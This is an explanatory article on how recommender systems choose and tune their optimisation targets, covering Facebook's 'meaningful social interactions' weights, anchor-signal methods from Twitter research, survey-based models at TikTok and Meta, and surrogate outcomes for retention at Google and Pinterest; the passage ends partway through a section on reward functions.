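# Automated selection of optimisation targets in social media and video recommendation: methods, company research and how to judge the results

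## How a feed is ranked, and which choices people used to make

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user of a service, usually without the user searching for it. Examples include Facebook's Feed, TikTok's For You page and YouTube's recommendations. Each has far more material than anyone will look at, so the order determines much of what people see. It also affects how much they use the service. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee wrote that use drops immediately wherever the company switches ranking off.

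A ranking system orders content to increase some measured quantity, such as clicks, minutes watched or return visits, which is called its optimisation target. People at the companies used to choose the target and decide how much each click or comment should count towards it. Companies now use statistical methods and automated search to make some of those choices. Since 2026 they have also used language-model agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step work, such as querying logs and editing code. The manual approach is best documented at Facebook, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave Congress a large set of internal documents in 2021.

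### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy compared five platforms in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found the same three stages in each. The system selects an inventory of posts it may show, ranks them, and then assembles a feed, adding advertisements and applying rules about variety.

Facebook (2021) described its own version in more detail. When a person opens the app, the system gathers the posts that friends, groups and followed pages have made since the last login. It adds some older posts the person never saw and some they did see that have since started a conversation among friends. The total averages more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Heavier neural networks then estimate how likely the person is to like, comment on or share each remaining post, among other actions.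 The system combines these estimates into one score per post, sorts by score, and makes a final pass to avoid, for example, showing several videos in a row. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, still includes the cut to about 500 posts. It also lists predictions of the chance that a person will scroll past a post and the time they will spend on an outside website after following a link.

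The step that matters most here is the one that turns many predictions into one score. The formula for it is the value model, and it is usually a weighted sum:

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one signal, which is a recorded behaviour or answer such as a like, a long watch or a survey response. For a signal measured in amounts, such as viewing time, p is the expected amount. Each w is a weight that sets how much its signal counts. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents with a formula of this kind, which added up weighted predictions for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video at all. The description that xAI publishes with the code for X also defines the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

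An example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. The chances for post B are 0.04 and 0.03, respectively. A like has a fixed weight of 1, while the weight of a comment varies.

| Comment weight | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | tie |
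| 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | B |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.94 | B |

B ranks above A once the comment weight passes 3, because B trails A by 0.06 on likes and gains 0.02 on A for each unit of comment weight. Only the ratio of the weights affects the order, since doubling both doubles every score.

A weighted sum gives a minimal role to actions a person rarely takes only if the weights are of similar size. Facebook's engineers described this effect as automatic and as an advantage of the method. In the bottom row of the table, a comment on post A is a tenth as likely as a like, but it still supplies three quarters of the post's score.

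Engineers can check the predictions against the log, which records whether the person liked the post. But the log doesn't record how much a like should count relative to a comment, so somebody has to choose the weights. To do that, they need a way to tell whether one set of weights is better than another.

### The measures used to judge a ranking

A company judges its success by a north star metric, which is a slow, high-level measure. At Facebook this was "daily active people", the number of people who use the service on a given day. Such a number is nearly useless for deciding which of two posts to show. Narayanan (2023) explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that companies have no good way to connect a single ranking decision with its long-term effect, but they learn within moments whether a user engaged with a post. They therefore use a proxy metric, a faster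 or less noisy measure that stands in for the north star metric. For example, comments and reactions per user during one week could serve as a proxy for whether people will still be using the app next year. This assumes that engaged users come back, which can be wrong.

Companies usually compare two versions of a ranking with an A/B test. They show each version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare the results, such as how many people in each group open the app on a given day. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups is probably due to the ranking. The result can still depend on how long the test runs. Narayanan recounts that Facebook found more notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year, and few tests run nearly that long.

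A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen, even if it improves the target. Facebook once trained models to recognise posts that surveyed users would call "bad for the world", so that it could rank them lower. The first successful version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. Because visit frequency was acting as a guardrail, Facebook deployed a weaker version.

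The last of these terms, the reward function, is used in training to turn recorded behaviour into the number that a ranking model learns to increase. In Narayanan's simplified picture of YouTube, a recommended video that the user ignores gives a reward of zero, and one that the user abandons after a minute gives a reward of one minute. Before 2012 YouTube rewarded clicks, and creators responded with clickbait thumbnails. A reward function applies to what users have already done, while a value model applies to predictions about what they will do. If a platform ranks by the one quantity its model is trained to predict, the choice of reward determines what the feed favours, as the choice of weights does elsewhere.

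### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had been setting ranking numbers by hand for years. Its 2010 formula, EdgeRank, combined a score for how close the user was to the poster with a weight for the type of item, and gave newer items priority. Engineers wrote the closeness rule and decided, for example, that photos should outrank text. Machine learning later took over predicting what each person would engage with, but people still set the weights on the different kinds of engagement. Facebook publicly changed those weights in 2018.

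Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal memos that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, while original posts by ordinary users kept falling, as they had for years. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. They suspected that the growing share of video and other professional content was the cause, but never established this.

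In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a new goal for the teams that build its products. Until then they had tried to show each user relevant posts, and now they were to encourage more contact between users and the people close to them. Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interaction, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that posts inspiring back-and-forth discussion would rank higher, and warned that publishers' pages might lose reach and referral traffic. He also said that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Facebook had a less public motive too, the fear of losing users. This motive was compatible with concern for well-being, and both led to the same metric, which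 the company called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

After Zuckerberg set the goal, News Feed staff worked out the weights in just over a month, according to an internal note of December 2017 that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments that had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments to predict how many further posts people would write. The weights therefore mixed evidence about what people find meaningful with evidence about what keeps them posting.

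At launch, a like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15 in the note that Metz describes, though Hagey and Horwitz give 30. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment counted as significant at about five words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment between strangers earned 9 points and a like earned 0.3. Reshares scored highly, considering what the surveyed users had said about them. Facebook ran three tests on subsets of users before the launch.

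The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily active people. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz describes a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose, and it is not clear how to reconcile the two accounts. The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 staff found that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was using a different balance, with more video, in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions. So weights that suit one country or year may not suit another, which is a practical reason to retune them more often than a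 committee can.

The change was received worse outside Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to the company in the autumn of 2018 that the material that spread was now the most divisive. His example was a post about things "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) cited data from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, showing gains for articles on divisive topics.

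These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 and Breitbart's fell 46%, and publishers who lose traffic will look for faults in the formula. A party that campaigns negatively may be glad to blame an algorithm. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But the company's own researchers were finding similar problems. In surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. In November 2018, a researcher who looked at BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and domains found that links with more negative comments got more clicks. Data scientists concluded that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshares.

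The firmest evidence came when Facebook changed individual weights and observed the results. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the weight given to the "angry" reaction. From 2017, each emoji reaction, including "angry", counted as five likes. A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in spam and clickbait. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to four likes in 2018. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut all reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and in September that year it cut "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change.

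Reason (2021) objected that press accounts had made too much of anger, since "love" carried the same weight and users clicked it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. This fairly corrects any claim that Facebook had singled out anger for reward, but it is a weaker defence of the weight itself. The value model scores each post separately, so a reaction that is rare across the platform can still make up most of the score of a post that provokes it, and posts that provoked anger were disproportionately likely to be harmful.

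The decision to go to zero was also an informal human judgement. Metz quotes a document from July 2020 in which staff had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Other weights were chosen just as informally. Facebook tended to set very high weights for features it wanted people to adopt, and live video at one point could count for up to 600 times the usual amount. Until the 2020 revisions, a comment of a single full stop was worth 15 likes. Narayanan suspects that those revisions created a new problem, because Facebook cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight of comments high, and divisive posts reliably get comments. He adds that nobody outside the company can know this without further documents.

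MSI had begun as a target, but by 2020 Facebook was also using it as a guardrail against changes to the metric itself. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on civic and health information had shown that this reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects. Zuckerberg was willing to test it more widely, but according to Stepanov's memo the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

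### Which of these choices software can take over

Milli and colleagues observed in 2023 that other companies, like Facebook, typically had employees choose the weights, using A/B tests, user surveys and qualitative judgement. Researchers had already studied automatic alternatives, including some that tried to infer how much a user valued an item directly from behaviour, without hand-set weights. According to Milli and colleagues, the simple weighted sum stayed popular because designers can understand it and use it to shape the platform, and because people may be better than the automated models at anticipating how publishers will exploit a formula. The history of the angry reaction only partly supports the second reason, since somebody at Facebook did anticipate the problem but the reaction's weight stayed well above that of a like for about three years.

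The manual process contained several separate decisions, and software can now make or propose each of the following:

- The worth of each signal, meaning how far a like or a long watch shows that a person valued something. Facebook used its survey of 69,000 people for this.
- The proxy metric that decides which version wins a test.
- The weights in the value model, which are the object of Instagram's present tuning method.
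- The formula itself, including which predictions enter it and whether it is a plain sum. The multipliers for friends and strangers in MSI were a decision of this sort.
- The code of the reward function, which YouTube has begun to give to language-model agents.

The choice of the north star metric does not belong on this list. A program can search over weights because a separate measure, such as daily active people, determines which setting did better, and the same is true of the other four items. A program could also propose a new north star metric, but ranking the proposals would require another measure, which a person would have to choose. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) raise this difficulty in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* when they ask what social media systems should optimise for, if not engagement.

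Even with a better search method, Facebook would still have had to decide what to optimise. The 2018 change mostly raised daily active people, while many users reported worse feeds, so a program set to raise daily active people would probably have kept it. The same program would have had no basis for choosing between weights of zero and 1.5 for the angry reaction, if activity really was the same at both. Facebook's staff could see a difference between the two weights because they had also measured misinformation.

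## Working out which behaviours show that a person valued something

People do the same thing on a feed for different reasons, so a platform has to infer how well each behaviour shows that a person valued a post. Someone may reply to a post because they are angry, click on it to find out what it is, or keep watching a video out of habit. Shao and Yu (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, describe the signals at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, as partial and often conflicting stand-ins for satisfaction, which nobody can observe.

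One way round this is to find an anchor signal, a rare signal that the company trusts to show what users value. The company can then work out the worth of common signals from how they relate to the anchor. Clicks on a "see less often" button or answers to a survey question can serve as the anchor.

### Value as a hidden variable at Twitter

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this idea to the notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose to send, such as news that an account had tweeted after a long silence. Their data covered every interaction with these notifications over three days. They assumed that a user either values a notification or doesn't, and treated this as a hidden variable, one that the log doesn't record. They aimed to estimate the probability that the user valued the notification, given everything the user did with it.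 A platform could then rank by that probability instead of by a sum with hand-set weights.

Their anchor was "See less often", which users could press on a notification in the app. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this gives a worth to other behaviours. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press "See less often" on 1% of them. Since they never press it on the valued half, they must press it on 2% of the unvalued half. Now take only the notifications that users replied to, and suppose the press rate there is 0.4%. If the rate for unvalued notifications is still 2%, then a fifth of the replied-to notifications were unvalued, and a reply indicates value with a probability of 0.8. In general:

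probability of value given a behaviour = 1 − (press rate where the behaviour occurred ÷ press rate for unvalued notifications)

This fails for clicks, because many people click on a notification to see what it is before they dismiss it, which makes presses common after clicks. If the press rate after a click were 3%, the formula would give a probability of −0.5. Milli and colleagues had this problem with their simplest model, which assumed that behaviours are connected only through value. It gave negative probabilities for eight of the 13 behaviours, including −1.194 for a click.

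They therefore let the press rate depend on whether the user had seen the notification in the app, clicked it there, or opened it from the phone's home screen. This version makes three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry some information about value whatever else the user did. Pressing it must not lead to any of the other recorded behaviours. Once a user has pressed it, knowing whether they clicked first must not change the probability that they valued the notification.

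The method also needs to know how often users click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. To estimate this, the researchers compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If users clicked on 2% of the random notifications and 3% of the chosen ones, for instance, the estimated click rate for valued notifications would be 4%. The researchers call this a heuristic and warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks can raise the click rate without raising value. It is also hard to believe that users valued none of the random notifications. The results therefore depend on these assumptions as well as on the anchor.

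The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given that they showed each behaviour. The starting probability was 0.5, and the researchers treated negative results as zero.

| Behaviour | Model without a link from clicking or opening to "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off phone notifications | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicked in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
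| Opened from the home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Spent many active minutes in the app afterwards | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Followed a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stayed for over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Favourited | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stayed for over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
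| Quoted | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the link, most behaviours seemed to be evidence against value. The full model also captures combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. When a user spent many active minutes in the app, the probability that they valued the notification was 0.906 if they had opened it from the home screen, but only 0.641 if they had clicked on it inside the app. This makes sense because someone who clicks inside the app was already using it.

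Milli, Belli and Hardt did not report whether their measure raised engagement. If value differs from engagement, they argued, a rise in engagement can't show that the measure works. They turned instead to a standard handbook on psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid:

- Content: whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value at all.
- Cognitive processes: whether people act for the reasons the researchers assume.
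- Internal structure: whether the parts of the measure relate to each other as expected.
- Relations with other variables: whether the measure predicts, for example, what users say in surveys.
- Consequences: whether users complain or leave once the platform ranks by the measure.

They tested only the third. The full model's results matched their expectations, for example that a favourite should count for more than a click. But they had added the link from clicking to "See less often" after an earlier version gave implausible results, so this agreement is fairly weak evidence.

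The high figures for replies and quotes call for caution. People also reply to and quote tweets to attack them, and someone who can't resist an argument has no particular reason to press "See less often", so the method will tend to count that argument as valued. Whether that is correct depends on what the platform means by value, which the choice of anchor largely determines. The researchers considered using the favourite as an anchor instead, but noted that people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

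Software can repeat the estimation whenever behaviour changes. For example, when Twitter's videos began to play automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. People still have to choose the anchor, for the same reason that they have to choose the north star metric.

### Three criteria for a weight

A signal can be good evidence of value and still deserve a low weight, because platforms rank by predictions of signals and some signals are hard to predict. In the later paper *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg judge each signal by three criteria. The first is how faithfully it tracks value, meaning how much more likely users are to show the behaviour on items they value more highly. The second is how noisy the prediction is, which depends partly on how much past data there is. The third is how hard the behaviour is for content producers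 to manipulate.

Their mathematical model has one user and two producers, and the user is best off when the item they value more ranks first. If producers don't try to influence the ranking, the best weight for each signal is proportional to

faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

If a comment is three times as faithful as a like, but its prediction has six times the variance because comments are rarer, the comment should get half the weight of the like. In simulations with more than two items, the formula matched the best weights closely when the valued items resembled each other, but less closely when they differed.

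The researchers then let producers put effort into raising a signal, for instance by writing a clickbait title. In their model both producers put in the same effort, so neither gains an advantage and the best weights for the user don't change. But the producers have wasted their effort, so they are better off when the platform puts more weight on signals that are hard to manipulate. They have little reason to manipulate when predictions are either so noisy that luck decides the ranking or so precise that a little extra effort can't change it.

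The finding that manipulation leaves users unharmed assumes that both producers face the same costs and that their effort doesn't change what the item is worth to the user. The second assumption seems wrong for at least some of the political parties that complained to Facebook, since they said they had made their posts more negative.

The researchers tested the formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, with counts of six reactions to each. They took "love" as the anchor and measured the faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. For each month of 2017, they calculated weights and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only links with at least 100,000 views. They compared three sets of weights: those from the formula, those based on faithfulness alone, and those Facebook used at the time, which gave emoji reactions a fivefold weight.

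The formula's weights gave users the most value, partly because the researchers had defined value by resemblance to "love". The same weights also put less misinformation and better-quality websites at the top, which is stronger evidence because neither measure had gone into the formula. But the researchers only re-ranked old links, so no user saw the new order and no publisher had a chance to respond to it.

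A signal's resistance to manipulation is the hardest of the three criteria to measure, because producers take time to adapt. The researchers suggest relying on judgement and on what producers say. Noise is easier to measure, because a company can retrain its model on resampled data and see how much the predictions vary. For faithfulness, the researchers suggest asking users whether they valued an item and checking which behaviours were more common on the items they valued.

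### Predicting survey answers for people who were never asked

Several companies now train ranking models directly on survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven platforms. Five of those platforms already used surveys to ask about individual posts, for example "Is this post worth your time?" A platform can choose at random whom to ask and about which post, so the answers depend less on the small group of users who produce most of the clicks and comments.

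Only a small fraction of users see any given survey, so the company trains a model on the answers it receives to predict how any user would answer about any post. The prediction enters the value model like any other signal.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok uses surveys for this purpose. One survey asks whether the user liked a video they had just watched, with three possible answers. Another asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and asks for the reason if the user says no or only for adults. A neural network predicts the answers from data about the user, the video and its author. Someone at TikTok still has to set the weight of each prediction.

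Some users are much more willing to answer survey questions than others, and the two groups may react differently to the same video. TikTok therefore trains a second model to estimate the probability p that a user will answer, and weights each answer by 1/p. An answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding counts five times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance.

TikTok measured accuracy as how often the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction raised this figure for the satisfaction survey from 0.742 to 0.766. For the quarter of cases where users were least likely to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. In A/B tests, the share of answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

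Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta asks randomly chosen users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale of 1 to 5. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model on them. The small model's inputs are the main ranking model's predictions and other data on users and videos. This design suits limited survey data because the small model only has to learn how predicted likes, viewing and other behaviour relate to the answers.

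Before this, Meta had used hand-written rules to infer interest. When it compared the rules with the survey, users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches the rules identified. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong. The share of true matches it found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Videos with high predicted interest now get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The improvement in ratings shows that the model does what Meta trained it to do. The rise in engagement is more surprising, and Meta gives no margin of error for it.

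Survey answers can also be used to check a model trained another way. Shao and Yu train their model at Kuaishou mainly to handle uncertainty in behavioural signals, and report that its ranking agrees better with users' questionnaire answers.

### Which question to ask

When the anchor is a survey, the team has to choose which question to ask. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large Meta video platform between December 2024 and January 2025: how well the video matched the user's interests (in the same words as the Reels survey), whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. Each question received between 58,872 and 76,263 answers across 18 countries.

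The researchers then tested which answers helped predict whether a user would come back the next day. A model using past behaviour and other user data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised its accuracy to 83%, while neither of the other two answers made a significant difference.

This seems to conflict slightly with Meta's report that ranking Reels by the interest question improved retention, but both can be true. A person's answer about one video may do little to predict whether they return the next day, while a whole feed of better-matched videos could still bring people back.

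Meta also tested ranking by the return question. It boosted videos where the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38 and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026 percentage points), a gain only just distinguishable from zero. The falls in negative feedback were larger and clearer, at 1.36% for reported content and 2.6% for "not interested" feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues say the results don't establish longer-run value to users.

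The return question is the closest of the three to the company's north star metric, but someone who regrets how much they watch could truthfully answer "very likely", so it may not be the best of the three for measuring what is good for the user.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can also change the answers. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that answers to "Does this post make you angry?" differed greatly from answers about whether it would make other people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey dealt with this by making most of its options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

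A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it is likely to produce. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A survey question chosen this way isn't independent evidence of what users want, though this one may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation.

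### Why an anchor can mislead

Survey models are still weak predictors of individual answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Small improvements can still add up over a very large number of rankings. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better on some subjects than on others, citing cats and politics as an example.

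Weighting can't fully correct for people who don't answer. TikTok could check its accuracy only on people who did respond, including some whom it had expected not to. People who never respond may differ from all of these, and the data can't show whether they do. Yu and colleagues add that some users may answer at random.

On most platforms represented at the workshop, at most a few percent of users used any ranking controls other than following accounts. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Negative reactions were still informative. When Facebook added predicted dislikes to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

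An anchor may also mean different things to different people. One user may press "See less often" because a tweet is bad, another because they have already seen the news, and a third because they get too many notifications. Survey answers vary in meaning too. When TikTok tested which features mattered most to its predictions, the top three were language, region and device. People in different places may like different videos, or they may differ in how readily they say they like something, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

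A behaviour can also change its meaning once the platform rewards it. If comments raise a post's rank, creators will ask for comments, and a comment becomes weaker evidence that anyone valued the post. Regularly re-estimating the weights can correct for some of this if the anchor stays reliable, but anchors can be manipulated too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that Twitter users reported or dismissed tweets to benefit themselves or a cause. If "See less often" lowered a post's rank for everybody, the post's opponents would have a reason to press it whatever they thought of the notification. Some platforms limit how much such signals count, or score users by trustworthiness. Random surveys are harder to abuse because users can't choose to be surveyed.

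Another partial safeguard is to use evidence other than the viewer's own reaction. Many platforms give posts a quality score, from paid raters or from a model trained on their judgements, and many workshop participants had found that higher predicted engagement often goes with lower quality. Looking at who engaged can also help, because a like can be better or worse evidence depending on who else liked the post. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments which drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those which appealed to one side.

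A test lasting a few weeks can favour ranking without quality scores even when the scores increase use of the platform in the long run. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

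## Finding early signs that a person will keep coming back

YouTube's and Facebook's tests of quality scores had one result after a few weeks and a different one much later. A platform could try to avoid this by training its ranking model on retention, the companies' term for whether people are still visiting months later, but that outcome arrives late, is rare, and is hard to attribute to any one recommendation.

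*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the first two problems with Google researchers' data from an unnamed platform with billions of users. Of 2 million people who began as occasional visitors, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. When the researchers followed users for ten months, the median time for this change was 14 weeks. A model trained on the change would be learning from recommendations that were months old, and almost all of its examples would be people whose habits stayed the same.

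The hardest problem may be working out how much a single recommendation contributed to a person coming back. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare this to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. Someone who still listens to a podcast on Spotify after two months may have found it through search, seen it again on the home page and heard an episode in a playlist, and a different team runs each of those features. Even when Spotify makes a large and lasting change to its recommendations, an A/B test often can't distinguish the effect from ordinary variation in behaviour.

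### When an early outcome can stand in for a late one

Companies look for a surrogate outcome, an early result that they can use in place of a later one. The idea comes from medicine. A trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure after a few weeks because waiting for heart attacks would take years.

A surrogate is valid if the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate. For a feed, this means that once we know the surrogate, knowing which recommendation the person saw tells us nothing more about whether they will return:

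P(return | surrogate, recommendation A) = P(return | surrogate, recommendation B)

Suppose the surrogate for whether someone will return is the length of their visit. An upsetting video might keep them watching for another half hour but make them less keen to open the app the next day. Visit length misses this second effect, so the longer visit wrongly suggests that they are more likely to return. Using several surrogates together can capture more of the ways a video affects return. *The Surrogate Index* (Chetty, Athey and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term measures in this way to estimate a long-term effect.

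A further complication is that ranking changes stay in place after the test and keep affecting people. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the surrogate method to such lasting changes. The adapted method performed better than existing methods on two WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users.

A company also has to work out how the surrogate relates to return in the first place, and ordinary logs can mislead it. Heavy users do more of everything, including returning, so almost any activity will seem to predict return. In this invented example, 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users differ in how much they click:

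| | Click a lot | Click little |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who return | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Light users who return | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All users who return | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

People who click a lot are more than twice as likely to return as those who don't. But clicking makes no difference within either group, so a feed that got everyone to click more would not increase the number who return. It could even reduce that number. If clicking a lot lowered the chance of returning by five percentage points in both groups, 63% of the people who click a lot would still return, compared with 32% of the others.

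Comparing people with similar levels of activity removes this error, but not the influence of things the company doesn't measure. For example, someone planning a wedding will save more pictures this week and come back more next week, whatever the feed shows them.

### Screening behaviours against later visits

The Google researchers began with a list of behaviours that might matter. These included how widely a person's viewing was spread over topics, how often they rewatched something, how much of their viewing was long or nearly complete, what share of topics they kept returning to, and how much time passed between visits to the home, search and viewing pages.

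They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which occasional visitors in the first month would be frequent visitors at the end of five months. It scored 0.691 on the measure TikTok used for its survey model, where guessing scores 0.5. To deal with the heavy-user problem, the researchers split people into six groups by how many items they had consumed in the first two weeks. Within those groups, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, which suggests that part of the original accuracy came from differences in activity.

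They chose two surrogates that ranked consistently high across the groups: the spread of topics and the time between visits to the home page. The second was a much stronger predictor, which is not very surprising, since a person who soon returns to the home page has already started doing what the model is meant to predict.

The behaviours that changed most were not always useful early signs. As occasional visitors became frequent ones, the share of topics they kept returning to rose from 15.3% to 46.9%, but this share was among the weakest predictors at the start. The increase may result from visiting more often.

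Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a similar screening method at Pinterest in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They looked at users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and recorded what each did on a chosen day. They then checked whether each user was active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% were. This two-week horizon is much shorter than Google's five months.

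Pinterest started with 174 measures of behaviour and combined them into about 1,000 candidates. To allow for how much people browse, it divided each person's actions by the number of Pins they had seen and compared the result with that person's usual rate. Somebody who normally saves 2 Pins in every 100, but saves 5 in every 100 on the chosen day, scores +0.03 whether they saw 100 Pins or 1,000. This reversed the apparent meaning of several behaviours:

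| Behaviour | Link with later activity, without allowing for Pins seen | Link after allowing for Pins seen |
|---|---|---|
| Light engagement with many categories | Positive | Negative |
| Clicks on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Using many parts of the service | Positive | Negative |
| Deep engagement with many categories | Positive | Positive |
| Exploring from one Pin to related Pins | Positive | Positive |
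| Saves | Positive | Positive |

Clicks behave here much as they did in the invented example. The result for light engagement also qualifies Google's finding about the spread of topics. Google's researchers point out that their measure tends to rise with the number of items a person consumes. Their frequent visitors were also concentrating more on a few favourite topics. Both studies are compatible with the view that trying many topics is a good sign mainly when a person explores some of them further.

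Pinterest looked for the same pattern within single visits. After a user enlarged and saved a Pin on the home feed, the visit was expected to continue for 7.8 more requests to the service, compared with 4.45 from the home feed in general. People whose visits lasted longer than five minutes also came back sooner, by a median of about 2.2 hours. Pinterest infers that deeper actions lead to longer visits, longer visits to faster returns, and faster returns to retention, but acknowledges that the evidence is observational. Having a free evening could explain several of these links, and returning two hours sooner does not show that someone will still be visiting next year.

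### From early signs to rewards

Google put each of its surrogates into a reward function. Its ranking model already received a reward when a user consumed a recommended item. The researchers multiplied this by a number that depended on the item's effect on the spread of topics:

new reward = original reward × exp[5 × (spread with the item − spread without it)]

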